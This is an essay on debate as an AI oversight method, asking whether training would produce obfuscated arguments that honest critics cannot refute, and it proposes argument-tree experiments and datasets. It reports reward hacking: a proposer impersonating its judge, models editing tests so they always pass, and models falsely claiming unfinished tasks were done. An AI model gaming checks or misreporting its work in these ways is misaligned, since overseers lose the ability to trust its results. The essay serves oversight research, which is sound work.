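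A reader suggested that a critic from the same model family as the judge might miss the same errors, and the team thought this likely. If so, a critic from another family might expose an error without being more capable. Another reader objected that a critic that is free to agree is not really an opponent, and that the arrangement is closer to an elaborate grading system than to debate.

Training with an adversarial reward would make this kind of failure harder to see. As in the mathematics debates, the critic would rarely endorse an answer by the end, so an objection would not show that the critic had detected an error.

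Telling the critic that the answer is wrong, but not where, would help distinguish an overlooked error from an obfuscated argument. A critic that had overlooked an ordinary error might find it on a second look, whereas an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would learn nothing from the hint. If the hint did not help, the critic might still just be too weak to find the error, so the next step would be to give it more time or try a stronger critic.

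## How far reward hacking supports the worry about obfuscation

The worry that debate training will produce obfuscated arguments depends on two premises:

- **Existence:** on questions that matter, debaters could win with obfuscated arguments, at least under rules lenient enough to let honest debaters win.
- **Discovery:** training would lead debaters to use those arguments.

Reward hacking shows that training finds dishonest ways to win when they are available, which is evidence that it would discover obfuscated arguments if they exist. It is almost no evidence that they do exist. The proposer that wrote the judge's verdict into its own solution won because the judge was easy to fool, and a judge can be just as easy to fool on a subject where any competent opponent could find every flaw.

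Buhl and colleagues keep the premises separate in their safety case. They need a debate protocol that does not reward obfuscated arguments and an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model is not passing up much reward it could have earned. If the reward is mostly trustworthy, they argue, this guarantee means they do not need to search for hidden scheming. But if obfuscated arguments exist and earn more reward than honest ones, the same guarantee implies that the model will use them. The safety case therefore cannot assume that training will fail to find such arguments, so the protocol has to keep them from earning more than honest ones.

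### Which questions allow obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano expect trouble when a model answers a question quickly using concepts it learned from data, but those concepts don't help it find the flaw in a false argument or convince a judge that its own argument is sound.

Nobody knows how many important questions fit this description. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. When a reader asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument, Barnes replied that their definition of stability seemed to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. An argument must also be compact. She thinks debaters can give up some stability to make an argument more compact, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the argument reveals which debater is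 dishonest.

Irving added that the honest debater must know how to answer the subclaims. Without that condition, a mathematician could rewrite a problem in an algebraic form that spreads the answer over a large amount of redundant evidence. The resulting argument would be stable, but no real debater could use it.

Whether there are obfuscated arguments that earn reward also depends on the debate's rules. Prover-estimator debate and a newer protocol by Li and colleagues both prevent obfuscated arguments from earning reward, but they also exclude some honest arguments. The newer protocol makes honesty the best strategy on each individual question that has a suitable argument, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average. Under either protocol, the remaining worry is that some important questions may have only sensitive arguments.

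Safety research itself may be full of such questions. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. The agents and the humans working with them would have to estimate the probability that the next generation is covertly pursuing its own aims. Their estimate would combine many research results, which might share assumptions, methods or the model that produced them.

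Suppose ten papers support a conclusion and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.015%. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that most of them are wrong is 10%. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, but Bowkis and colleagues expect others to remain unknown. Independent evidence is the main known source of stable arguments, so an honest debater may not have a stable argument when the evidence shares assumptions.

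### What optimisation selects for

The evidence that models can discover exploits on their own is much stronger. Nobody taught the Google DeepMind proposer to impersonate the judge, yet nearly all of its solutions eventually did so. Li and colleagues note that even slightly misconfigured programming environments often lead models to cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass. Training can reinforce a trick without the model or its developers understanding why it works. This is consistent with the worry about obfuscated arguments, which do not require anyone to plant a flaw.

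Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimising research for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose that 10% of wrong answers are subtly wrong and the rest obviously wrong, and that reviewers approve 80% of the subtle ones and 10% of the obvious ones. Subtle errors then make up 47% of the approved wrong answers. If the model learns to imitate the approved answers and reviewers judge its new answers in the same way, the figure rises to 88%.

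In debate, a good critic helps filter out the errors it can find and explain, so the errors that survive are increasingly those it cannot find or cannot explain. Reward hacking would then be a warning of what happens after debate has removed the simpler exploits. The success of critics in the mathematics runs would make that warning more serious, because it suggests that debate can remove ordinary errors and leave the harder ones behind.

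This is a serious argument, but it assumes that models already make obfuscated arguments. A filter can only select from the errors that models make. Suppose that one wrong answer in 1,000 relies on an obfuscated argument and that critics catch 99% of the others. About eleven wrong answers survive, and the obfuscated one has gone from 0.1% of all wrong answers to 9% of those that survive, although there is still only one. Training will produce more only if such arguments win more often than the alternatives, and if there were none to begin with, their share stays at zero.

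The errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe are also ones that human reviewers miss but an equally able opponent might find, unless it shares the same blind spot. They expect some AI mistakes to escape reviewers because people don't make similar ones, even though these mistakes might be easy to correct. They add that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and claim only that optimisation "could" make errors harder to spot over time.

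### An update with invented numbers

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that obfuscated arguments exist and an 80% chance that training would find them if they do, so they give the whole worry a 40% chance. They then find out that models trained against learned judges exploit those judges. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of seeing judges exploited | Probability after |
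|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments exist and training finds them | 40% | 95% | 41.3% |
| They exist but training does not find them | 10% | 80% | 8.7% |
| They do not exist | 50% | 92% | 50% |

The worry is right only in the top row, where the observation has a 95% chance. Averaged over the other two rows, the chance is 90%. The new probability is therefore

(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.413.

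The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observation if the worry is right, divided by its chance if the worry is wrong. Here it is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the probability that the worry is right rises only from 40% to 41%. Both chances are high because learned judges make exploitable mistakes whether or not obfuscated arguments exist.

A reader who put the chance of judges being exploited if the worry is wrong at 70%, not 90%, would move from 40% to about 48% on the same news. The lower figure is hard to justify, though, because "AI safety via debate" had already noted in 2018 that reinforcement learning produces agents that fool their reward functions. Further experiments of the same kind add even less, because anyone who has seen several judges exploited will expect the next one to be exploited too.

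The small rise in the table comes entirely from the row in which training misses the arguments. The probability that the arguments exist stays at 50%. Even proof that training finds every winning strategy could raise the worry's probability only to 50%, because it would not show that the arguments exist.

An observation with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the person's probability for the worry from 40% to about 87%. That is well above the 50% they give to existence, so the observation would have to support existence as well as discovery.

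### Cheap exploits come first

The same experiments are weak evidence that training doesn't lead to obfuscated arguments. Models trained in debate have learned to bluff, complain about wording and denounce every answer, and no one has observed them building an obfuscated argument. But if a debater can win by writing in capital letters, training does little to reward harder strategies.

The exponential rule from the example of confident wrong answers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest arguments win 60% of debates, arguments that use a simple trick win 95%, and obfuscated arguments win 97%. At the start, 1% of arguments use the trick and one in a million is obfuscated.

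The trick becomes more common than honest arguments when the training pressure *k* reaches about 13. Obfuscated arguments don't overtake the trick until *k* reaches about 460, because they win only two percentage points more often. If the judge learned to see through the trick, so that it won no more often than an honest argument, obfuscated arguments would become the most common kind when *k* reached about 37. Even 37 may be too low, since a real run might never sample an argument that occurs one time in a million.

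Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told the proposer to give wrong answers. With the handicapped judge and no critic, the proposer took longer to start exploiting the judge than under ordinary instructions. They suggest it spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. By then its reward was quite high, so it had less to gain from exploiting the judge and learned to do so more slowly.

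The human debates over physics followed the same order. Besides evasion and shifting definitions, one fairly easy tactic for dishonest debaters was to make several true claims that together gave a false impression. The honest debater had to dispute a single claim, and none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano describe a rule that added a question to each round about which answer the claims together supported. A dishonest debater could also keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle, which is one reason debaters had to pay to choose the next topic. After the team made rules against these tactics, obfuscated arguments stood out as the remaining problem.

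Developers of debate training will probably go through a similar process. The word limits on critiques blocked one exploit, and better judges will block others. Each improvement leaves fewer exploits that are easier than an obfuscated argument, so a record compiled while judges are easy to fool is weak evidence about later training.

Honest arguments are also an alternative to obfuscation. In the mathematics runs, the proposer could solve most of the problems, so solving them was a good way to win. Honesty is less useful for winning when the correct answer is out of reach. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' evaluations on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These are also simple exploits, but they suggest that dishonesty becomes more attractive when honest work cannot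 earn the reward.

### What the experiments had room to find

The tasks also left little room for obfuscation, because the mathematics solutions were short enough for a critic to check every step. We would therefore expect these experiments to find no obfuscated arguments whether or not the worry is right. Suppose the chance of finding none was 95% if the worry is right and 99% if it is wrong. Finding none would then lower a 40% probability that the worry is right to 39%.

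In a 2025 comment on the post about prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that the experiments that followed the 2020 work, whether or not they used debate, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". As a result, he said, too little empirical work had got into the details. His comment predates the 2026 training runs, but those used short problems and so had much the same limitation.

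Barnes replied that the usual experimental design contributes to this. An experiment that tests whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many examples, so each one has to be quick and shallow. She would rather experiments tested whether well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with the debates reach the right answer very reliably.

A few obfuscated arguments are hard to detect when judges often make mistakes anyway. If judges are right in 80% of 400 debates, the standard error of their accuracy is 2 percentage points. Obfuscated arguments that decided eight of those debates would lower accuracy by at most 2 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. An experimenter who expected judges to be right almost every time would investigate all eight.

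### How often obfuscation would arise

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in earlier empirical work, citing the 2020 account of the physics debates. They say this suggests that obfuscation is "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning a state that a process tends to settle into.

Those debates resembled training in one respect, since the debaters kept looking for whatever still worked as the rules changed. But the debaters were people who knew they were testing a method, and nobody trained a model on the verdicts. Barnes arrived at the Bernoulli argument by accident, but she and Christiano built the published trees deliberately. The debates are reasonable evidence that able debaters can find such arguments, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning would converge on them.

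It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond physics, since the problem was not significant in the reading-comprehension debates of 2023. A reader of the 2020 post summarised it as claiming that an expert can generally find arguments for a falsehood that contain a flaw an equally competent expert cannot identify, and asked whether this was specific to physics. Barnes called the summary great and added that the arguments only have to look unsuspicious to the judge.

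In her 2025 comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes described two classes of hope. One is that the problem rarely comes up in practice. She thought fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is organised might be enough to defeat her recipe. Alternatively, for anything the debaters know, there may usually be a compact and stable honest argument that wins.

She thought exceptions to the second possibility were easy to find, and gave Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing any translations. Such a model may know what a sentence means without having an argument for it that a person could check. But she said these cases may be relatively rare. She also said that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and that they might have built more stable arguments by using independent lines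 of evidence.

Her other class of hope is that someone will design a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know which branch of an argument contained a flaw, if there were one. The judge could then trust some long and sensitive arguments that current protocols reject, even if obfuscation is not rare.

Barnes hoped that obfuscation is rare, based on her doubts about the recipe and about how well the honest side played. Neither she nor Brown-Cohen and colleagues had a measured rate to cite. The two positions are compatible, since obfuscation could be common when experts explain physics to laypeople and rare elsewhere. Irving, who co-wrote the paper that calls obfuscation a likely attractor, agreed with Barnes's comment in a reply.

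## Observations that would count for or against obfuscation

If obfuscated arguments are rare, an honest opponent who knows that a conclusion is false should usually be able to say where the argument for it goes wrong, but if they are common, the opponent should often have to guess. Most experiments with learned judges provide little evidence either way because they did not record whether the opponent could locate the flaw.

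| Observation | Evidence for or against obfuscation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent is confident that the conclusion is false but locates the flaw no better than chance | For | Obfuscation requires this kind of ignorance, and a biased judge does not cause it |
| False arguments still win when the judge is right about every leaf claim it checks | For | The judge's errors at the leaves cannot explain these wins |
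| Such wins become more common as arguments grow | For | A single flaw is harder to find by searching a larger argument |
| Opponents trained alongside the proposer keep locating flaws as arguments grow | Against | The opponent has some way to find flaws that does not depend on checking most of the argument |
| Judges can tell honest arguments from dishonest ones of the same size | Against | They can reject a dishonest argument even if nobody finds its flaw |
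| Reward rises while accuracy falls | Compatible with either | Any exploitable fault in the judge can cause this |
| Winning arguments become more confident or aggressive | Compatible with either | Style can sway a judge whether or not the flaw is easy to find |
| The judge accepts false answers when there is no opponent | Compatible with either | Nobody has tried to refute them |

The observations in favour of obfuscation are much stronger together than separately. A critic that does no better than chance may just be weak, so it also matters whether it rates the conclusion as false. An able estimator facing an obfuscated argument would confidently rate the main claim as false and be uncertain only about its parts. In a transcript published by Guan and Hou, the estimator seems to have been uncertain about the main claim as well, since it gave probabilities near 50% at every level of the argument,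 although it could read the passage under discussion.

Evidence that judges can recognise dishonest arguments would have to come from debaters trained against those judges. Barnes and Christiano point out that if obfuscated arguments had a distinctive feature, judges could use it to discredit them. But once a judge penalises that feature, training favours dishonest arguments without it.

### A proposed experiment with argument trees

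No published study appears to have run the experiment proposed here. Two copies of one model, a proposer and a critic, debate an answer that both recognize as false. The proposer defends it with a tree in which each claim rests on two subclaims, so a tree of depth *d* has 2^*d* leaves. As in the formal-logic construction, exactly one leaf is false. The experimenters know which one, but the debaters do not.

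The judge is right about any leaf it checks, but it checks only the eight that the critic chooses. The proposer wins unless one of those eight is the false leaf.

A critic that checks eight leaves at random misses the false leaf 75% of the time at depth 5, where there are 32 leaves, and 99.2% of the time at depth 10, where there are 1,024. A critic that can always tell which branch is flawed reaches the false leaf in *d* steps and needs only one check. The next table shows how often critics with different abilities would find the false leaf in eight checks.

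| How often the critic picks the flawed branch at each split | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 25% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 59% | 11% | 2% |
| 90% | 93% | 62% | 37% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the critic is equally reliable at every split and checks the most suspicious leaves first. If its reliability is *p*, the leaf it suspects most at depth 10 is false with probability *p*^10. The next seven leaves each depart from its preferred path at one split, and each is false with probability *p*^9(1 − *p*). The chance that eight checks find the false leaf is therefore *p*^10 + 7*p*^9(1 − *p*).

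Even a critic that is right 90% of the time at each split does much worse in deeper trees, so an increase in dishonest wins as arguments grow does not show that the critic is guessing. Measuring the critic's reliability at each split is a better test.

To test whether a critic can locate the flaw better than by guessing, the experimenters could show it the top of the tree and ask which branch contains the flaw. Whatever it answers, they would then give a fresh copy the branch that does contain the flaw and ask again. A tree of depth 10 provides ten answers this way. About 200 answers, or 20 trees, would usually be enough to distinguish a critic that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing, provided the answers are independent. Using only debate results would take about 150 trees, because the better critic would win only 3.4% of debates, compared with 0.8% for the guessing critic.

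The experimenters should also vary how much effort the critic can spend, because an argument is not obfuscated if the critic finds its flaw after a little more thought. At depth 10, a critic searching at random would succeed 0.8% of the time with eight checks, 3.1% with 32 and 12.5% with 128. If more thinking time greatly improves the critic's success with the same eight checks, it is doing more than searching at random.

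Two control conditions would make the results easier to interpret. In one, the false leaf would contain an ordinary arithmetic mistake, and the claims above it would make clear which branch to follow. A critic that failed here would be too weak for the main test. In the other, the experimenters would pick a secret number, run it through a function that is hard to reverse, and publish the output. Each leaf would claim that a particular block of numbers does not contain the secret one. The debaters would know that one of these claims is false, but could find it only by trying the numbers. A critic that did much better than chance here would probably be picking up accidental clues.

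The experiment also needs honest trees of the same size, with no false leaves. Suppose half the trees are honest and the critic guesses which leaves to check. At depth 10, the eight checks raise the judge's chance of classifying a tree correctly from 50% to only about 50.4%. If judges do much better than that, they can recognise honest arguments in some other way, which weakens the case for worrying about obfuscation.

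### What to measure before and after training

In this experiment, the experimenters supply the flawed trees. Testing whether training leads to obfuscation would require the debaters to write their own arguments.

Before training, researchers would collect arguments for false answers from the untrained proposer and record:

- how confident the critic is that the answer is false before it reads the argument;
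- how often it picks the flawed branch at each split;
- whether a copy of the proposer can locate the flaw when asked privately;
- how often false arguments win when the judge's leaf verdicts are correct, and how often honest arguments of the same size win.

They would then train both debaters using only the judge's verdicts, without telling them to hide flaws or rewarding them for doing so, and repeat the measurements on new questions. The proposer's private answer matters because an argument is not obfuscated if the proposer knows where its flaw is.

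The untrained and trained critics should also each examine both the untrained and the trained proposer's arguments. Suppose the untrained critic picked the flawed branch 85% of the time in the untrained proposer's arguments, and the trained critic does so only 60% of the time in the trained proposer's arguments. In trees of depth 10, the chance of finding the false leaf in eight checks would fall from 44% to 3%. If the trained critic still scores 85% on the old arguments, the new arguments are harder. If it scores only 60% on those too, training has made the critic worse at finding flaws. This seems possible, given the critics that learned to denounce correct solutions.

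A drop to 60% would still leave the critic better than chance. Evidence of obfuscation would be stronger if neither critic could beat chance on the new arguments, even with more time to think, while both remained sure that the answers were false. It would be stronger still if these arguments won more often than before training.

The main practical difficulty is locating the flaws. Model-written arguments may contain several flaws or have ambiguous leaves, so someone must check every leaf. At two minutes a leaf, an expert would need about an hour for a tree of depth 5 and 34 hours for one of depth 10. Questions with leaves that a program can check would take much less work, but they might not resemble the questions people want to use debate for.

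For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. This would help detect judge exploitation but would be less reliable for detecting obfuscated arguments, since the more powerful model might also miss their flaws.

### Why planted flaws are not enough

Planting a flaw lets researchers test whether a critic can find it. But it does not show that debaters would produce such a flaw in training, because the researchers invented it. Training might never generate a similar argument, or might favour an easier way to win. For example, when Kenton and colleagues told a proposer to hide errors in its solutions, training led it back to solving the problems.

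Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. An altered step may fit badly with the steps around it, which gives the critic a clue. But if researchers keep only the flaws that critics missed, those flaws will be harder to find than usual.

### Datasets with known errors

The most relevant published dataset is *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which combines five collections of questions and long solutions, with expert notes on what is wrong and, in most cases, where. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out that oversight research mostly tests whether a judge reaches the right verdict and seldom whether the judge found the real error. When the errors are known, researchers can see whether a critic has found a real flaw or persuaded the judge with a bad argument.

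The Python650 collection contains 648 programming problems, each with a correct or faulty program and explanations from GPT-4 for and against it. Human programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 explanations that argued for the right verdict. So a critic can be right that a program is faulty without identifying what is wrong with it.

Python650 also comes close to testing an equally able opponent. The researchers had GPT-4 insert subtle bugs into working programs, then selected 325 faulty programs that it failed to recognise as faulty when asked whether they worked. But GPT-4 was not told that there was a bug to find. The human reviewers usually agreed on which programs were faulty, and were asked to supply a test that each faulty program would fail.

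Another collection, GPQA Diamond Plus, has 191 difficult science questions. Experts revised deceptive solutions so that a non-expert might believe them even after searching the internet. They also had to give each solution a clear first error, ideally one that other experts would agree on. This requirement makes the collection useful for testing critics, but it tends to exclude obfuscated arguments, since equally able experts should be able to find the error.

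The flaws in a third collection, CELS, were not planted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued both sides of 113 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Specialists reviewed every sentence and classed 39% as flawed and another 18% as ambiguous. A critic who picked a sentence at random would often find a flawed one, unlike in an obfuscated argument, where very few steps are flawed. With so many ambiguous sentences, it would also be hard to provide a judge that is right about every leaf.

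Recchia and colleagues mention obfuscated arguments as one reason debate might work less well on harder questions. But their dataset was not designed to measure the problem, and the models that wrote its arguments are several generations old.

### Tests aimed at debate and reward hacking

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, from April 2025, looks for weaknesses more directly. It trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on the simplified Codenames task. In some runs, an adversarial incentive rewarded the model for clues that the flawed judge scored highly and an unflawed judge scored poorly. The table shows how this incentive changed the results on 4,096 test games. The true score is the number of good words, out of six, that the partner guessed.

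| Protocol | Judge | True score, without → with the incentive | Judge's accuracy, without → with the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
| No critic | Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Critic | Negligent | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| Critic | Biased | 2.60 → 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The incentive lowered the judge's accuracy much more without a critic. With a critic, it lowered accuracy only when the judge had a bias, which the critic could not correct.

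Obfuscation wasn't possible in the experiment because a critic could consider every possible objection. A critic objects by naming a bad word that the partner would choose before one of the target words. With four bad words and at most six targets, there are at most 24 objections. A commenter on the post also pointed out that a critique "can never be too good" in this setup, because the best one names the bad word that determines the true score. The commenter suggested adding neutral words that a critic could pass off as bad, to test whether a negligent judge becomes too pessimistic.

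Researchers could use the same incentive in the tree experiment, rewarding the proposer for false arguments whose flaws the critic cannot locate. If the proposer still produced none after long training, that would be stronger evidence against discovery than a failure under ordinary debate rewards. Success would show that a model can learn to write such arguments, but not that ordinary debate training would lead it to do so.

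Guan and Hou were interested in obfuscation, but they report that they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and kept the debates shallow to save computation. The subclaims often drifted from the claims they were supposed to support, and the language models that checked the leaves gave noisy verdicts.

They recommend fixing these problems before testing obfuscation. Researchers would first make the leaf verdicts reliable, then collect coherent arguments and train the estimator to give accurate probabilities on them. They would wait until joint training was stable before introducing deep trees with hidden flaws, including branches that are much harder to check than others. This order makes sense because otherwise a failure to find the flaw could have causes other than obfuscation.

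### Plans at the UK AI Security Institute

No published dataset appears to have been built specifically to measure how often obfuscated arguments succeed. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, UK AISI invites researchers to create one, made up of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments. The agenda gives no design or results.

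Such a dataset would help establish whether obfuscated arguments exist on realistic questions. It would not show how common they are, since its creators would choose questions that allow them. Estimating their frequency would require a broader sample of questions, chosen without regard to whether anyone had found an obfuscated argument for them.

A related dataset could test how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters would see a textbook proof, and the judge, who could not see it, would decide whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

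UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* also proposes experiments with people. In one, participants would carry out prover-estimator debate, which the institute describes as not yet empirically tested. Guan and Hou have since tried the protocol with models, but no trial with people appears to have been published. Another experiment would make small changes to the inputs of an oversight method and measure how much its outputs change, which could show whether the stability that prover-estimator debate needs is common in practice.

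A simpler experiment would be to give the published physics trees to physicists who have not seen them. When a reader asked Barnes and Christiano whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that she would be excited to see people test this. If a tree has 30 nodes and one flaw, eight nodes chosen at random will include the flaw 27% of the time. If physicists with eight choices found the flaw much more often than that, the result would cast doubt on the best-known examples of obfuscation.
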